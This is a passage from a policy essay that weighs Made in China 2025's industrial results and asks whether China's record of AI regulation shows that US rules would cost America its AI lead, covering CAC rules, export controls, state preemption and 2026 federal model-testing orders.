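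The damage is visible even in the plan's best sectors. Most Chinese makers of electric cars and batteries are unprofitable, and wind turbine makers have fought their own price war. Profits at makers of computer-controlled machine tools fell 76.6 percent in 2024, though their revenue fell only 5.2 percent. According to Mischer, at least a fifth of China's industrial companies were losing money in 2025, the highest share since the early 2000s.

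Companies with too much capacity also export the surplus. In 2023 and 2024 the volume of China's exports grew more than twice as fast as their value, so prices were falling. Foreign customers got cheap goods, and their governments responded with trade barriers, including EU duties on Chinese electric cars. *European Chamber Highlights Costs of China’s Technological Leadership Ambitions* (2025), from the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, calls continuing with the same methods "an extremely high-risk strategy".

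Debt is harder to blame on the plan. China's debt grew from 142 percent of GDP in 2006 to 254 percent in 2016, so most of that increase came before the plan began. But local governments pay most of the cost of industrial policy, and they now have to cut other spending. Meanwhile, growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, has stagnated for a decade, although the plan was meant to make Chinese industry more productive.

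Mischer suggests that Chinese officials tolerate losses in the hope that one of the many competitors will eventually make a decisive breakthrough. If security matters more to them than returns, waste doesn't prove that the policy failed by its own standards.

### How much the plan caused

The evaluations mostly compare China's results with its targets or with its position in 2015. They don't estimate what would have happened without the plan, and there are good reasons to think much of the progress would have come anyway.

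China's share of world manufacturing rose from 14 percent in 2008 to 26 percent in 2015, but only to about 29 percent by 2023. The share grew much faster before the plan than after it, although a country that already makes a quarter of the world's goods has less room to gain. Several of the plan's successes were also well under way when it began. Chinese companies had about 85 percent of the home market for high-speed trains by 2009 and over 95 percent of the market for wind turbines by 2015. China delivered 5 percent of the world's ships by tonnage in 1999, 36 percent in 2015 and 53 percent in 2024.

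This is evidence that the 2015 plan was less of a turning point than its fame suggests, but not that the state was unimportant, because the government had backed these industries for years. Shipyards, for instance, received an estimated $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013. Naughton (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, identifies 2006–2015 as the stage in which Beijing chose sectors, so the plan came at the end of it.

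The rest of Chinese manufacturing is the closest thing to a control group for the plan. Rhodium Group found that China's share of world exports grew faster in most of the plan's sectors than in goods outside it. In power equipment, the share rose from 28 to 40 percent. But planners tend to choose industries that already look promising, so these sectors might have grown faster without the plan.

The size of China's market helped, since Chinese companies could grow large before they had to compete abroad, but it wasn't enough by itself. China went from 49 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2016 to 470 in 2023, with heavy subsidies for buyers, yet foreign companies still supply the best robots.

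Private companies and investors also deserve some of the credit. BYD is a private company, and many electric-car start-ups relied for years on money from investors looking for the next big winner. DJI had half of the North American drone market in 2015 and now has almost 70 percent of the world market. It received subsidies and state investment, but the Green Book set only vague goals for drones. In medicine, Blaugher and colleagues give part of the credit to reforms that streamlined drug approval from 2015, after which many more new drugs entered development.

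American pressure both hindered and helped the plan. After Washington restricted Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, Beijing put far more effort into self-reliance, and Chinese buyers had a reason to try local suppliers they would once have ignored. A Chinese scholar told the South China Morning Post that Western containment had been speeding up this effort. The newspaper attributes China's failure to replace foreign measuring equipment partly to a lack of US sanctions. Cotton-picking machines also fit this pattern, since Chinese models took over the home market after American restrictions related to forced labour in Xinjiang.

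In advanced chips, however, export controls probably delayed China, since a chipmaker can't practise on machines it isn't allowed to buy. Nobody knows how far China would have got without tariffs and sanctions, so the plan's results don't prove them ineffective, contrary to the newspaper's headline.

### Naughton's warning

Thierer and Haaland's 2021 study for Mercatus quotes Naughton's warning that China could face acute or chronic economic trouble within three to ten years. Counted from 2021, that period runs from 2024 to 2031, so it is too early for a final verdict.

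China had not suffered an acute crisis by the end of 2025. The evidence of chronic trouble is much stronger, and includes slower growth, stagnant productivity, widespread losses and strained local budgets. According to Beyond the Horizon, a Brussels think tank, the US-China commission's 2025 annual report describes a "two-speed" economy, in which manufacturing success has harmed the economy's structural health. The property slump and the pandemic also did great damage, and no evaluation separates their effects from the plan's.

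So the warning looks at least partly right about China's economy. But Thierer and Haaland used it to support a broader prediction that China's experiment would end no better than other countries' attempts at planning, and that prediction has been less accurate in technology. Chinese companies became much stronger while the wider economy weakened. A government that favours producers over households can get both results at once, at least for a while.

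### Where state backing worked

Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies gained most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market, or had no established global leader. Electric cars met all three conditions, and the state could supply the money and much of the early demand.

Access to foreign knowledge mattered too. Foreign makers of high-speed trains had to share their technology with Chinese partners to enter a huge market, and they now compete with the state-owned company they taught. Beijing had no such leverage over leading chipmakers, since its export factories needed their chips. Only three companies in the world make commercial jet engines, and they guard what they know.

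Money was also less effective where progress depended on basic research, as in new materials, or on a long record of reliability. Chinese farmers can get subsidies for buying Chinese machinery, yet foreign brands such as John Deere still have about 80 percent of the high-end market.

State backing can therefore produce real capability, but how much depends heavily on the industry. It worked best when Chinese companies already had a technology, or could get it from a partner, and needed to produce it cheaply and in large numbers, and worst when a few foreign companies held knowledge they wouldn't share. Official targets are a good guide to what Beijing wants, but whether it will succeed is easier to predict from the structure of the industry.

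## Whether the plan's record shows that regulation would cost America its AI lead

The industries where Made in China 2025 succeeded had subsidies, state banks willing to wait for repayment, public buyers and protection from foreign rivals. Few of them owed much to light regulation, and a restrictive rule even gave Chinese battery makers their protected market. The plan's successes are therefore evidence about state support, which might help an American decide whether to subsidise chip factories but has little bearing on whether California should pass a safety law.

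Medicine comes closest to an exception, since faster drug approval seems to have helped. That supports the narrower claim that a faster regulator helps companies that need its permission to sell. For AI, the better evidence is what happened when China regulated its own AI companies.

### What Chinese AI companies have to do

China's first binding AI rules, issued in December 2021, covered recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news or video feed. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces them to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance, whose apps the Communist Party saw as a threat to its control of public discussion. Platforms must let users turn recommendations off and must adjust their lists of trending topics to suit the government. The rules also protect delivery workers scheduled by algorithms. Some demands, such as the duty to "actively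 transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

The most durable part was a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and later rules reused it. Developers whose algorithms can sway public opinion must tell the CAC how they trained them and on which data, and submit a security self-assessment.

China followed with rules on synthetic media in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Providers must register their algorithms, check users' real names, and label generated content that could mislead the public.

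The 2023 rules on generative AI were much more demanding. The CAC's April draft would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could guarantee. The final version was softer, but companies still had to register and test a model before releasing it to the public. The model must answer thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subversion of state power to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be "correct". Developers have to screen their training data in a similar way.

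Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that these requirements slowed Chinese companies at first. Some waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI. Beijing has since added rules on labelling AI content, psychological harm to users and job losses.

### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He argues that China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. When China's generative AI rules took effect in 2023, its best models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Less than two years later, DeepSeek was competing with the American leaders.

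Sheehan doesn't think regulation caused this. He concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete, and that the American proposals under serious discussion are far lighter than the rules Chinese companies already face.

His evidence refutes the claim that serious regulation must make a country lose the AI race. It doesn't show that regulation did little to hold back Chinese AI, because nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without it, and those that left generative AI might have built something good.

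Chinese regulators also relaxed their approach. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars and companies, including Baidu, pushed back against the April 2023 draft until the CAC softened it. Beijing postponed a comprehensive AI law, and its economic planning agency gained influence over AI policy. The economy was weak, and officials had seen from ChatGPT that China was behind. An opponent of regulation can fairly point out that Chinese leaders loosened regulation when they thought they were losing.

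But most of the rules they loosened were still in draft. Chinese companies didn't have to pass a 90 percent test to release a chatbot before 2023, but they did afterwards. The regulatory burden grew while China was catching up, though by less than the CAC had first planned.

Singer and Sheehan also cite faster approvals, with 238 generative AI services registered in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. These totals overstate the increase because the rules were in force for only four and a half months of 2023. If all 64 registrations came in those months, the monthly pace rose by about 40 percent.

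The comparison with America has other weaknesses. Censorship and regulation keep the main Western competitors out of China, so a Chinese company waiting for approval lost little ground to OpenAI at home. Chinese companies were also behind and could learn from what the leaders had already released, so a delay might hurt a leader more. Finally, Chinese regulators mostly test for politically acceptable answers, whereas the American laws on the most advanced models mainly address catastrophic risks, so the burden of one kind of rule is a poor guide to the burden of the other.

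### What drove Chinese AI

If regulation didn't stop Chinese companies, that may be because they had state support. China's recent history is a rough test of this.

From 2017 to early 2020, AI companies in China had plenty of money and few rules. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38 percent. Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and after the 2017 AI plan they steered this system of funds towards AI. Chinese companies came to dominate facial recognition.

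ChatGPT showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind in language models. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese leaders had thought of AI mainly as a set of specific applications, such as surveillance and speech recognition. So they misjudged which technology would matter, as Japan's Fifth Generation planners had, but Chinese companies, unlike Japan's, recovered.

A supporter of deregulation could blame the lag on the crackdown of 2020–22, when Chinese regulators targeted Ant and Didi and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The crackdown may have discouraged investment. China's AI rules came too late to explain much of the lag, since the first took effect in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT's release.

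DeepSeek, the company that did the most to change opinions of Chinese AI, was a small start-up connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer. The close state attention that Singer and Sheehan describe came after DeepSeek succeeded. Provincial officials reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some employees reportedly had to hand over their passports.

The state's role in larger companies is also less direct than Americans often assume. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, studied corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies of companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. They found that the state usually holds minority stakes. It can influence strategy through board seats and preferred shares, but private managers, often the founders, run the business. Local governments mostly win cooperation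 with subsidies, tax breaks and grants. Cheng and Lim don't measure how much this support achieved, and they acknowledge that public documents don't reveal every channel of influence.

Sheehan thinks policy matters far less than researchers, capital and computing power. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba can build at scale. Most of the universities that train these researchers are public, so the state deserves some credit, but funding public universities is a much older and broader policy than any AI plan.

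Chinese companies also release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. This helps explain how quickly Chinese AI has spread, because a province or hospital can adapt DeepSeek's model for a fraction of the cost of training one. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to do so in 2025, while venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter.

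Some of China's progress may have come from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation helped. If it helped a lot, China will close part of the gap however lightly the United States regulates.

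Limited access to advanced chips has held China back in AI. Washington began restricting exports of these chips in October 2022, but the effect was modest at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled them and Nvidia designed new chips that complied with the rules. By mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan thought a shortage might be delaying DeepSeek's next model.

American companies have since regained some of their advantage. Sheehan attributes this recovery to their greater capital and computing power, and gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with extraordinary cybersecurity abilities. As of December 2026, the strongest models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

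The Chinese state supplied money, customers and a protected home market, but there is little sign that it directed the breakthrough that alarmed Washington.

### Who would pay for American rules

The best case for light regulation doesn't depend on China's plans. Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they burden small companies most. A start-up with ten employees may need nearly as much legal advice to understand a new law as a company with a thousand, and it needs more for each state with a different law. President Trump made this argument in his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" that are especially hard on start-ups, but he didn't estimate the cost.

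China has local variation too. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu argues that both countries are moving towards fragmented AI governance, in which local authorities and companies share regulation. But companies can cope with varying local subsidies much more easily than with varying local restrictions, so this only partly answers the complaint about local variation in America.

Even a good measurement of costs for start-ups wouldn't show who will win the race, because start-ups and frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, often face different laws. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was about discrimination by algorithms, which can affect many ordinary businesses. The state replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law based on notices. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is aimed at what one sponsor called a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin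 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The start-up argument is strongest against laws that barely affect frontier developers, but the race argument is about those developers, which can easily afford lawyers.

For those companies, time matters more than money. The best available figure for delay comes from China, where some companies waited several months in 2023. If America's lead is also a matter of months, a similar wait could use up much of it, at least in the models that customers can buy. Developers would keep training new models while they waited, so their lead in unreleased models would shrink less. A duty to publish a safety plan or report accidents doesn't delay a release in this way, but an independent audit could if the developer had to pass it first.

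Opponents of regulation usually cite Europe as a warning, and it has far fewer leading AI companies than the United States or China. But the European Union's AI law began to take effect only in 2024, when Europe was already behind, so if regulation caused most of the gap, it must have been older regulation. China also regulated heavily without the same result. Sheehan thinks this is partly because the two regulated differently. The EU wrote one comprehensive law, whereas Chinese regulators issued narrow rules quickly and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to shape. On this view, Europe's record is a better argument against the EU's way of regulating than against regulation in general.

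### The race as a lobbying argument

Sheehan says opponents of AI regulation constantly invoke competition with China. Wu objects that treating the race as a contest between democracy and autocracy hides the power of private companies and makes Americans think they must choose between big government and hardly any government.

Events in May 2026 show why critics are suspicious. Trump was about to sign an order on government testing of powerful models, but he cancelled the ceremony, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way. He had reportedly taken calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser, David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed in June cut the testing period from 90 days to 30.

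The executives could be right even though they had an obvious interest in a shorter review. If the American lead is only a few months, waiting 90 days before every major release would be a serious disadvantage. The objection is weaker against a voluntary programme, since a company could decline to wait.

Supporters of more AI regulation also appeal to fear of China. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called Chinese AI rules a "wake up call" and warned against letting China "write the rules of the road". Because both sides make this appeal, claims about the AI race need separate evidence.

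### What Washington has done

The moratorium on state AI laws failed in the Senate in July 2025. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

Trump then acted without Congress. In his order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make the states that passed them ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order describes a race against "adversaries" but does not mention China or any Chinese plan.

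In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that none of the past year's main attempts to do so was a statute.

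Congress has moved towards having AI companies accept federal duties in return for fewer state ones. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

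The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with other sponsors, includes part of that draft. It would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Floor preemption has become more likely because Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

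The testing order of 2 June 2026 looks mild as written. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but public release could come after the release to partners. The order also disclaims any mandatory licence.

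The government's later actions were stricter. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, reports that in mid-June the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The public lost access to the model until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of vetted organisations.

Critics from different camps concluded that the arrangement amounted to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing system in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reported that officials had finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it. The consultancy Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that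 the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

American companies still led in December, so these restrictions evidently didn't end the country's lead. They are a weak test, because the Fable ban lasted less than three weeks, but they were among the most direct limits on releasing advanced American models in 2026. Both came from the federal government, so preempting state law would not have prevented them.
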